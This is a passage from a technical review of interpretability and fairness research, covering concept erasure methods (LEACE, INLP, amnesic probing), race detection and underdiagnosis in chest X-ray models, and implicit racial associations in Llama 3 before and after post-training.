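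He and colleagues first tested LEACE on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They chose 85 pairs of attributes, treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret, and computed the embeddings with four general-purpose image models. Each attacker was a classifier trained on erased embeddings labelled with the secret and tested on photographs of other people.

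On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the secret had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, because the eraser had estimated the means from a sample. Small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. When the attacker also knew the task label, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing. Most of the 85 task-secret pairs were only weakly associated, so most of this leakage occurred because LEACE can't stop nonlinear attackers, rather than because the task and the secret conflicted.

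In the X-rays the association was strong. To remove only what the embedding reveals beyond the diagnosis, He and colleagues modified LEACE so that it equalizes the means of patients with and without a drain separately within each diagnosis. The result is still a single formula that the hospital can apply to every X-ray without knowing the diagnosis, though it needs both labels to fit the formula. They compared the two versions on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

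| AUROC | Before erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Drain, within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Drain, within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker could still guess the drain among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, even though knowing the diagnosis doesn't help within that group. As with hidden stratification, an auditor who checked only the overall figure could easily have missed this and approved the embeddings. The attacker's overall AUROC was 0.804, while someone who knows only the diagnosis can reach about 0.886 (0.5 + 0.77 ÷ 2), so the embeddings appeared to add nothing.

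The task-conditional version recovered about three quarters of the performance that the linear probe for pneumothorax lost under LEACE, and the best attacker was no better at predicting the drain among patients with the same diagnosis. But it preserved the overall association between drain and diagnosis, so an attacker who saw only the embeddings predicted the drain better than under LEACE (0.857 against 0.804). It is therefore unsuitable for an overseer who wants the attribute to be unpredictable altogether. It also needs enough cases of every combination of attribute and diagnosis, and each fit had only about 100 patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. On CelebA, it had an advantage only for strongly associated pairs, and the improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

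Erasing the drain made the linear probe worse at finding untreated patients, although one might hope for an improvement because pneumothorax detectors often rely on drains. The probe's AUROC for telling an untreated pneumothorax from an X-ray with neither condition fell from 0.886 to 0.808 under LEACE and to 0.854 under the task-conditional version. For treated patients, LEACE lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.614, much as expected from the example with the score of 0.23.

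He and colleagues then fitted the erasers on the same embeddings the hospital would release, to check how much of the linear leakage came from sampling error. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. The task-conditional version brought both close to 0.5. The leakage their proof predicts therefore does occur, but here it was much smaller than what a neural network could recover.

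They also tested a method proposed by other researchers for medical embeddings, which subtracts the average difference between the groups from each patient's embedding according to that patient's attribute. This made the drain easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than in the original embeddings, raising the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14. When drain and diagnosis are associated, the average difference between the groups is partly a difference in diagnosis, so subtracting it from everyone with a drain separates them from patients who have the same diagnosis but no drain.

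Neither experiment hid a demographic group in medical data. But the proofs don't depend on what the attribute is, so they also apply to sex or race wherever a disease is more common in one group than another.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a category, removing that category should make the model perform worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the activations in BERT's last layer, which has 768 numbers per word, and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. Because any edit might reduce accuracy, they compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions. With no edit, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

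| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Correct words after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did no harm. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much damage removal caused.

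The positive findings vary in strength. Parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also counted grammatical relations as important, but this is hard to judge because the procedure deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting as many at random did nearly as much damage. The finding about phrases depends on the setting. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

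After a category is removed from one layer, later layers may recover it. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had turned some of the remaining nonlinear information back into a form that a linear probe could read. So if removing a category doesn't change the model's answers, the reason may only be that the model has recovered it.

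Belrose and colleagues addressed this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser for the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit an eraser there, and continue to the last layer. The erasers cannot all be fit on the unedited model, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. INLP removes so much that applying it to several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

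Researchers removed information about parts of speech from the activations of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions at every layer had no effect. An older method, which ignores the correlations between activations, raised the error to 3.24. Anyone who had used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

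Even LEACE may overestimate how much a model relies on grammatical information. In Pythia 12B, another of the seven models, scrubbing raised the error to 3.20 bits, above the 2.66 bits of a program that uses only word frequencies. A model that had lost only grammatical information should do better than that program. Some of the increase probably occurred because scrubbing gave the later layers activations unlike any in training.

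### When erasure damages the wrong feature

Kumar and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They proved that a gender probe tends to put some weight on profession when the two are correlated. INLP removes whatever direction the probe uses, so it also removes some information about profession.

Suppose each person's embedding has two coordinates, m for profession and g for gender, and a classifier calls someone a doctor if m is above zero. This classifier ignores gender. A slanted gender probe has weights 0.6 on m and 0.8 on g. After INLP removes its direction, the profession coordinate becomes

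m′ = 0.64m − 0.48g

Suppose two people have m = 0.5, one with g = 1 and the other with g = −1. Before the edit, the classifier called both doctors. Their coordinates afterward are −0.16 and 0.80, so it now calls only the second a doctor. An edit meant to remove gender has made a fair classifier depend on it. A researcher using amnesic probing would see the answers change and wrongly conclude that the original classifier relied on gender.

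Further rounds don't repair the damage. Kumar and colleagues proved that each round shrinks the embeddings, so enough rounds leave nothing. In experiments with four datasets, including one on tweet sentiment, INLP removed more of the features needed for the task as the correlation grew, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They found a similar weakness in adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while preventing a probe from finding the category. The probe's accuracy can drop to chance while the network still uses some information about the category.

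The controls in amnesic probing don't rule out this error. One control removes random directions for comparison, but a random direction is unlikely to line up with profession, so removing it would do little harm. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back to the model as an explicit label and retrained the last layer. If performance recovered, they took this as evidence that losing the property had caused the damage. But in the example above, adding 0.48g to m′ recovers the profession exactly, so the classifier would pass this control once it was given g, even though it had never used gender.

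LEACE does less damage because it removes fewer directions, but it has the same problem with correlated features. If more of the men than the women are doctors, the difference between the average man and the average woman includes a difference in profession, and LEACE removes both. The task-conditional version avoids most of this by equalizing the means within each profession, but the researcher must know which correlated feature to hold fixed.

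### Gender has no absent value

Some properties can be absent. For example, a review may not mention the price, and a researcher can compare it with one that does. Gender is harder to treat this way, because an embedding with gender removed is still a point in the embedding space, and that point may not be gender-neutral.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that both "female" and "male" lay on the female side of zero on their gender direction, perhaps because people often write "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse". Zero was therefore not halfway between the two words, and they had to recentre such pairs before balancing them. LEACE moves both groups' averages to the average of the whole dataset. If 80% of the biographies in the dataset describe women, this "genderless" average lies four fifths of the way from the men's average to the women's, and a different dataset would produce a different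 one.

Erasing an attribute from an embedding may in effect change the attribute's value instead of removing it. Every word has a part of speech, for example, and after Elazar and colleagues erased that category, BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs. "And" became "rotate", and "of" became "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT predicted as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982.

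Comparing two real values of a concept avoids the difficulty. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines a concept's effect as the change in a model's output when the concept goes from one value to another, such as from male to female, with all the random influences on the text held fixed. Activation patching also compares two real values, so it leaves nothing blank.

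The researcher still has to decide what else changes along with gender. Toker and colleagues specify in advance which features of a person depend on which others. When they change one feature, they update those that depend on it before a language model writes the new text. If a screening model gives lower scores to CVs with career breaks, and the researcher assumes that women take more of them, changing a man's CV to a woman's may add a break and lower the score. A researcher who changed only the name and pronouns would find no effect of gender in the same model.

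## Chest X-ray models that can tell a patient's race

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through a detector's mistakes, which was possible because a drain is easy to see. Radiologists generally believe an X-ray doesn't show race, so an auditor who relied on them would have had no reason to check whether a network could detect it.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict race from three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR (from a Boston hospital), CheXpert (from Stanford) and a private collection from Emory University. Together, the collections covered about 209,000 patients. The labels were patients' self-reported race, limited to Asian, Black and white. The team left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them in different ways, and Native American patients because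 there were too few.

On new patients from the same collection, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.99. The AUROC was still 0.96 to 0.98 at other hospitals, so the networks were not relying only on the practices of one X-ray department. Networks trained on other images had somewhat lower AUROCs of 0.92 for neck X-rays, 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

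*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares three radiologists with a model trained on X-rays and reports. The radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, guessed the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. A linear probe on the model's activations was more accurate than they were.

### Degraded images and possible explanations

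Gichoya and colleagues degraded the images to try to find out what the networks were detecting. With X-rays shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels, the AUROC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but networks could still predict race from them. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

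They also tested whether race could be guessed from known differences between the groups, such as weight or illness:

| Cue | Collection | AUROC from the cue alone | AUROC from the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnoses | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |

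Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team also clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears. The AUROC remained about 0.95, although some bone may have stayed visible. It was also about 0.95 among patients with no recorded disease. However, a network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal rates of disease in each group reached only 0.75, possibly because balancing the groups left fewer training images.

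These tests make it unlikely that any one of the listed cues explains the result, but they can't rule out a mixture of cues that nobody measured. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes such a case in heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but they predicted race poorly, and worse still at new institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race from other known differences between the patients.

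Gichoya and colleagues doubted that developers could make an X-ray model "colorblind", because they had found no part of the image that could be removed to hide a patient's race. They recommended that medical datasets include patients' self-reported race so that auditors can compare a model's results across racial groups.

### Underdiagnosis by group

The finding caused alarm partly because researchers already knew that X-ray models make different errors for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines networks that label an X-ray "no finding" when they detect no disease. It defines the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients whose X-rays the network labels "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors see first, those patients would wait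 longer.

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which the network wrongly labeled patients healthy was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The network was also less likely to falsely report disease in these same groups, so it was more inclined to label them healthy, not simply less accurate for them.

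The pattern for women and younger patients also appeared in CheXpert. It reversed in a third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The rate for people over 80 is unreliable because it is based on very few images.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the groups differ in more than race or sex. In CheXpert, between 7% and 9% of images of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race. Among women under 40, the share was 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. A single cut-off score for "healthy" will produce different error rates in such groups even if the signs of disease look the same in each.

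Their second objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Suppose 100 Black patients are ill, and doctors miss the disease in 10 of them and record "no finding". The test would count a network as correct if it repeated those 10 mistakes, and would count 10 errors against a better network that detected the disease. Because the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, the test can give the fairer network a lower score.

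Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels might be biased, but they saw this as a reason for more concern, since a network could add its own bias to the doctors'. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the networks were fair, but their argument weakens any conclusion about what causes the gap. The cause matters in practice because it determines the remedy. A hospital can easily change a cut-off score, but correcting wrong labels requires experts to read the images again.

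### Testing whether a disease detector uses race

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that medical models can recognize race and "appear to make use of this capability" when they produce different results by race. Part of their evidence was that race could be read from the features of networks trained only to detect disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined that inference in three steps in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021).

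They first trained a network to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race. This amounts to a linear probe on the last 1,024 activations. They then did the same with networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race. The results on CheXpert were:

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
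| Disease detector, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as from the disease detector, so its success can't show that the detector came to represent race through training to detect disease. The probe's scores are also far below the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues obtained on CheXpert by training a whole network to predict race.

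Even if a detector's features contain race, its final layer might not use it. Suppose the detector has two features, x₁ and x₂, and scores disease as x₁ + x₂, while race corresponds to x₁ − x₂. Patients at (3, 1) and (1, 3) both receive a disease score of 4, but a probe can separate them by their race scores of 2 and −2. Glocker and colleagues therefore treat being able to read race from the features as necessary, but not sufficient, for the detector to use race.

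The second step dealt with the differences between patients that Bernhardt and colleagues had raised. With a single cut-off at which the detector wrongly called 20% of all ill patients healthy, it did so for about 23% of ill Black patients in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. The team then redrew the test images at random, with repeats, so that each race had equal weight and similar ages and rates of disease. This brought the underdiagnosis rate close to 20% in every group. But the detector still missed more pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, and in CheXpert it was also worse at telling Black patients with an effusion from those without.

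In the third step they examined the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations differ most. Patients with and without disease separated along the first direction, and younger patients lay towards the "no finding" side, but the racial groups overlapped. For comparison, they trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its first direction mainly separated patients by sex, its second by disease, and its third and fourth by race. These directions are at right angles, so moving along the ones for race hardly changes the position on the one for disease. Being trained to predict race and sex as well didn't make this network better at detecting disease.

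Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detector used race, but they warned that plots can miss weak associations. Black patients' scores for pleural effusion were shifted in both networks. The first two steps are more convincing than the third, because a direction that accounts for little of the variation can still affect a diagnosis. They did not edit race out of the activations in any of the steps to see whether the diagnosis changed.

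### Encoded demographics and performance at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the medical condition, the group of interest, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe could predict age, sex or race from the last layer, and how much error rates differed between groups.

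Among networks trained in the ordinary way, those that encoded more information about a patient's group also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Yang and colleagues concluded that the networks used demographic features as shortcuts, though they accepted Glocker and colleagues' point that a network can encode race without using it. The correlation could also arise because some training settings increase both the gap and the amount of group information a network encodes.

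Their experiments with corrections are stronger evidence. Some methods gave more weight to neglected groups, and others used adversarial removal to hide which group a patient belonged to. At the home hospital, several of these methods nearly closed the gaps in error rates with little loss of AUROC. But for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, so the same predicted risk was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in each group.

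The corrections did not hold reliably at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in their original collection were also more accurate elsewhere, but the same was not reliably true of fairness. In 5 of 16 combinations of condition and group, networks with smaller gaps in their original collection had larger ones elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. One network trained on CheXpert had almost no gap in underdiagnosis between the sexes there, but in Boston its underdiagnosis rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. The rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

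A developer who can't test at the new hospital must choose a network using the data already available. On average, networks whose features carried the least information about a patient's group had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than networks chosen for small gaps on the original data. This is a good reason to measure how well a probe can predict the group from a network's features. The evidence for race is weaker than it might seem from a study of five collections, because only CheXpert recorded race.

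### Foundation models in 2026

Hospitals and researchers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and add a small classifier for each task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took MIMIC-CXR embeddings from six such models, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient's attribute, and retrained the disease classifiers on what was left. The earlier work had not made this kind of edit.

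A probe could tell Black from white patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the classifiers' AUROC by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which the probe detected less well (0.77), lowered it by 0.018. The size of the drop depended most on how closely an attribute was associated with the disease in the hospital's records, which explained about half the variation.

Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers, so their experiment shows that the classifiers didn't need linearly encoded information about race, but it doesn't show that the original classifiers ignored race. A small neural network could still predict race from the edited embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.91.

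Removing race hardly changed the gap between racial groups either. The difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four groups averaged 0.071 before the edit and 0.070 after. This gap overstates the disparity, because no group was consistently far behind. Averaged over conditions, the groups' scores ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Some difference between the best and worst group will also appear by chance, especially when groups are small.

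*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 classifiers built on nine foundation models. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But when all patients had the same cut-off, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease.

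An invented example shows how both results can be true. In group A, two healthy patients score 4 and 5 and two ill ones score 7 and 8. In group B every score is three points lower, so the healthy patients score 1 and 2 and the ill ones 4 and 5. The classifier scores every ill patient above every healthy one in the same group, so its AUROC is 1 for both groups. A cut-off of 6 classifies everyone in group A correctly but misses both ill patients in group B. A cut-off of 3 finds them but raises two false alarms in group A.

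The same pattern appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of patients from each race. It also appeared when they used a network with random weights, so it doesn't require training on X-rays. Race may still play a role, since Glocker and colleagues predicted race from random features too.

The distinction also helps to explain an apparent conflict between two results on erasure. Kim and colleagues removed age together with two heart conditions and found that the age gaps in AUROC did not systematically narrow. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from CheXpert embeddings and measured underdiagnosis at a shared cut-off. With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 points higher for patients under 40 than for those aged 60 to 80, and erasure cut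 the difference to 5.4 points. An edit that shifts one group's scores can change its underdiagnosis rate without changing how the classifier ranks patients within the group.

The results for race were weaker. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty range included no change. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. BiomedCLIP's classifiers had underdiagnosed patients over 80 slightly less than the comparison group before erasure, but underdiagnosed them more afterward.

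Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. Setting a separate cut-off for each race would require the hospital to know every patient's race when it uses the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already pointed out that small groups provide too few cases to set a cut-off accurately, that the number of cut-offs multiplies when race is combined with age and sex, and that people don't always report their race consistently. Lotter reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate cut-offs for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. With that method, the hospital doesn't need to know a patient's race to use the model, but it still needs race labels in its test data to check whether the gap has closed.

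## Race in Llama 3 before and after post-training

The X-ray networks learned to detect race although nobody had trained them to. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite for a language model. Training meant to make the model fair seemed to make it less likely to interpret the words "black" and "white" as referring to race, and its answers to some questions became more stereotyped.

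Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and normally includes training meant to make it safe and fair. Meta published both a base model and an assistant version of Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B). The two versions of each size share their pretraining, so differences between them come from post-training.

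### Explicit and implicit questions

Psychologists measure explicit bias by asking people what they think of a group, and implicit bias by giving them an indirect task. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. If someone sorts faster when flower names share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words, that person presumably associates flowers with pleasant things. People who state egalitarian views often show a bias on such tests, and explicit and implicit scores correlate only weakly.

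Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a long dispute about what the indirect score means. The older view is that it reveals attitudes people hide or don't know they have. A newer view is that people absorb associations between things that often occur together around them, whether or not they endorse those associations. The newer view fits a language model well, since its training consists largely of learning which words occur together.

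Sun and colleagues adapted both kinds of question for language models and wrote 9,232 prompts. Each implicit prompt contains two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and an instruction to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour word once. In the matching explicit prompt, the model rates how far it agrees that one colour word is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". The prompts paired weapons with harmless objects, guilty with innocent terms, and unpleasant with pleasant adjectives. The team kept the length and wording of each pair of implicit and explicit prompts as similar as possible, and varied the order of the words.

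They scored the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word. A fair model should reject such links in the explicit prompts and score close to 0%. In the implicit prompts it has to make some pairing, so an even-handed model would score about 50%. The 70B model gave these results:

| Questions | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

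Post-training almost eliminated agreement with the stereotypes when the prompt stated them, but made the model more likely to produce them when it had to pair words.

The base model's scores are harder to interpret than they look. Base models often ignore instructions, and one that simply copied the order of the words would score about 50% on the implicit prompts. Suppose the base model had exactly the same associations as the post-trained one but gave arbitrary answers to 66% of the prompts. It would then score

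0.66 × 50% + 0.34 × 91.4% ≈ 64.1%,

which is the figure Sun and colleagues found. Some of the rise could therefore come from the model learning to do the task, not from a stronger association. Its explicit score of 49.6% is also about what arbitrary answers to an agree-or-disagree question would give.

### Names and the word "color"

Sun and colleagues also ran two versions of the test that made the meaning of the words clearer. One began with the sentence "Consider black and white purely as colors." The post-trained model linked "black" with the negative word in 93.6% of the implicit prompts, almost the same as without the sentence. The other replaced "black" and "white" with first names common among Black or white Americans, such as DeShawn and Jake. The share of negative words that the model assigned to the Black names fell to 38.5%.

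Sun and colleagues concluded that, without further context, the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours. They propose that post-training taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes, but that the model does so only when it represents these words as races.

The score for names is also below 50%, as is its whole uncertainty range (33.7% to 43.2%), so by the paper's own standard the model was mildly biased against the white names. Post-training apparently did more than make the model neutral once it recognized that the question was about race. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) likewise reports that post-training shifted models' internal scores in favour of Black applicants, which is hard to call blindness to race.

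### The race-blind score

To examine the activations directly, Sun and colleagues used a form of activation patching on the 8B models:

1. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. They chose "something" because the model gave the two answers similar probabilities.
2. They ran the model on one of the word-pairing prompts and saved the activations at "black" or "white" in one layer.
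3. They asked the first question again, but replaced the activations at "something" with the saved ones, near the start of the network.
4. They recorded how much the probability of each answer had changed.
5. They repeated this with activations saved from every layer and averaged the changes.

The race-blind score is

r = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race),

where ΔP is the average change in an answer's probability. If the saved activations raised the probability of "color" by 0.13 and lowered that of "race" by 0.05, the score would be 0.13 − (−0.05) = 0.18. A positive score means that the activations pushed the model towards "color", and a negative one that they pushed it towards "race".

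| Words in the prompt | Post-trained, implicit | Post-trained, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same, described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| First names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the post-trained model, "black" and "white" scored almost the same in the ordinary implicit prompts as in those that called them colours. The scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.94 across layers. First names pushed the same model strongly towards "race", so it could represent race when the words were clear.

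The base model's scores are all close to zero. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents both senses of the words about equally. But its score for names like DeShawn, which have no colour sense, was also only −0.038. More likely, the base model is bad at answering the multiple-choice question, so its answer barely changes whatever activations it receives. In that case the table shows that the post-trained model treats the words as colours, but not that post-training caused this.

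Because each model interprets its own activations, the method doesn't distinguish changes in a model's representations from changes in its readout, the way it turns those representations into answers. Researchers could separate the two by patching the base model's activations into the post-trained model, or by training a linear probe on names and applying it to "black" and "white" in both models, but Sun and colleagues did neither. Separate experiments address whether post-training generally changes representations or only readout.

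### Putting activations into words

A choice between race and color could miss other meanings, so Sun and colleagues also had the 70B models describe their activations freely. They saved the activations at "black" or "white" and inserted them into a prompt asking the model to explain what the activations meant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the descriptions into those about race, those about color, and those that were meaningless, and at least two researchers then checked each label.

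| Average number of race-related descriptions | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 129.6 | 96.4 |
| After post-training | 51.9 | 24.8 |

For the implicit prompts, the post-trained model produced about 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. This is better evidence that the base model represented race than the patching scores are, because a model that was merely bad at the task would be unlikely to produce so much text about race.

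But post-training also teaches models to be careful about mentioning race, and the model that supplied the activations also wrote the descriptions, so it may have represented race but described it less often. This seems to have happened to some extent, because race-related descriptions also fell by 60% for the explicit prompts, in which Sun and colleagues believe the model recognizes race. The additional drop for the implicit prompts is the best evidence for their explanation. However, the post-trained model was not always careful, and some of its descriptions were openly racist.

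### Supplying the missing category

If the stereotyped answers arise because the model is not representing race, making it do so should reduce them. Sun and colleagues tested this on the post-trained 8B model, which had linked "black" with the negative word in 97.3% of the implicit prompts. They saved its activations for the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them at the same two words in the implicit prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time. This cut the stereotyped answers to 71.2%, a little more than half the distance to 50%.

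The edit had the largest effect in the early layers and almost none when it began after layer 18 of 32. Editing layers 5 to 14 reduced the share of answers pairing "black" with the unpleasant adjective from 100% to 75%, with the guilty term from 100% to 82.5%, and with the weapon from 90% to 70%. With the best choice of layers, the weapon share fell to 57.5%. Each figure is based on only 40 prompts, so three answers change it by 7.5 points. The researchers chose the best layers using the same prompts, so the effect is probably somewhat inflated.

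A score near 100% has little room to rise, and any edit that disrupts the model's processing will bring it closer to 50%. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with activations from an unrelated phrase or from "Color: black and white", which would show how much of the drop came from race in particular. The weak effect in later layers doesn't replace that comparison, because by then the model may already have copied the relevant information from "black" and "white" to other tokens. In that case, editing the activations at those two words would do little, whatever the new activations contained.

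In the second intervention, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 431 examples written with GPT-4o, each pairing an ambiguous sentence with a reply that treats "black" and "white" as races. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Fine-tuning the first 20 layers cut the share of stereotyped answers from 97.3% to 42.3%, and fine-tuning only the last 12 cut it to 58.7%. The 55-point reduction came from this fine-tuning, although the paper's introduction attributes it to inserted activations.

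Sun and colleagues present the early layers as the better place to intervene, but the two versions were almost equally balanced on this test, since 42.3% is 7.7 points below 50% and 58.7% is 8.7 points above it. The early group also had more layers, and therefore more weights to train.

Training the early layers did less damage, which is a stronger reason to prefer them. After the team trained the last 12 layers, the model failed to give a definite answer to 17.4% of the explicit questions, even when the text contained one. The figure was 3.7% after training the early layers and 0.7% before fine-tuning.

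Fine-tuning also reduced explicit bias, which a critic might have expected it to increase. With the early layers trained, agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. On BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model answers from stereotypes, biased answers fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. But those questions already identify people as Black or white, so the words clearly refer to race. The training replies also mentioned unequal treatment, such as Black and white leaders facing different criticism because of "societal biases". The fine-tuned model may have learned both to treat "black" and "white" as races and to be cautious about racial stereotypes in general.

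### Behaviour in one model and activations in another

The contrast between 8.1% and 91.4% comes from the 70B model, but the patching scores and interventions come from the 8B model, which does not show the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. After post-training, the 8B model still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, even though its race-blind score on the explicit prompts was only 0.005. By the paper's measure, that score means it represented race there about as much as colour.

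Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since larger models tend to benefit more from safety training. They could add that the 70B model's descriptions of its activations are consistent with the patching scores. This makes it plausible that the larger model also treats the ambiguous words as colours, but it doesn't establish that inserting race into the model would change its answers.

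The explicit and implicit prompts also differ in more than whether they state the stereotype. One explicit prompt uses "white people" instead of "white", which makes it clear that the question is about race. Some of the gap between the explicit and implicit scores may therefore come from the clearer wording. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only this model family and one pair of ambiguous words.

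### A colour association or racial bias?

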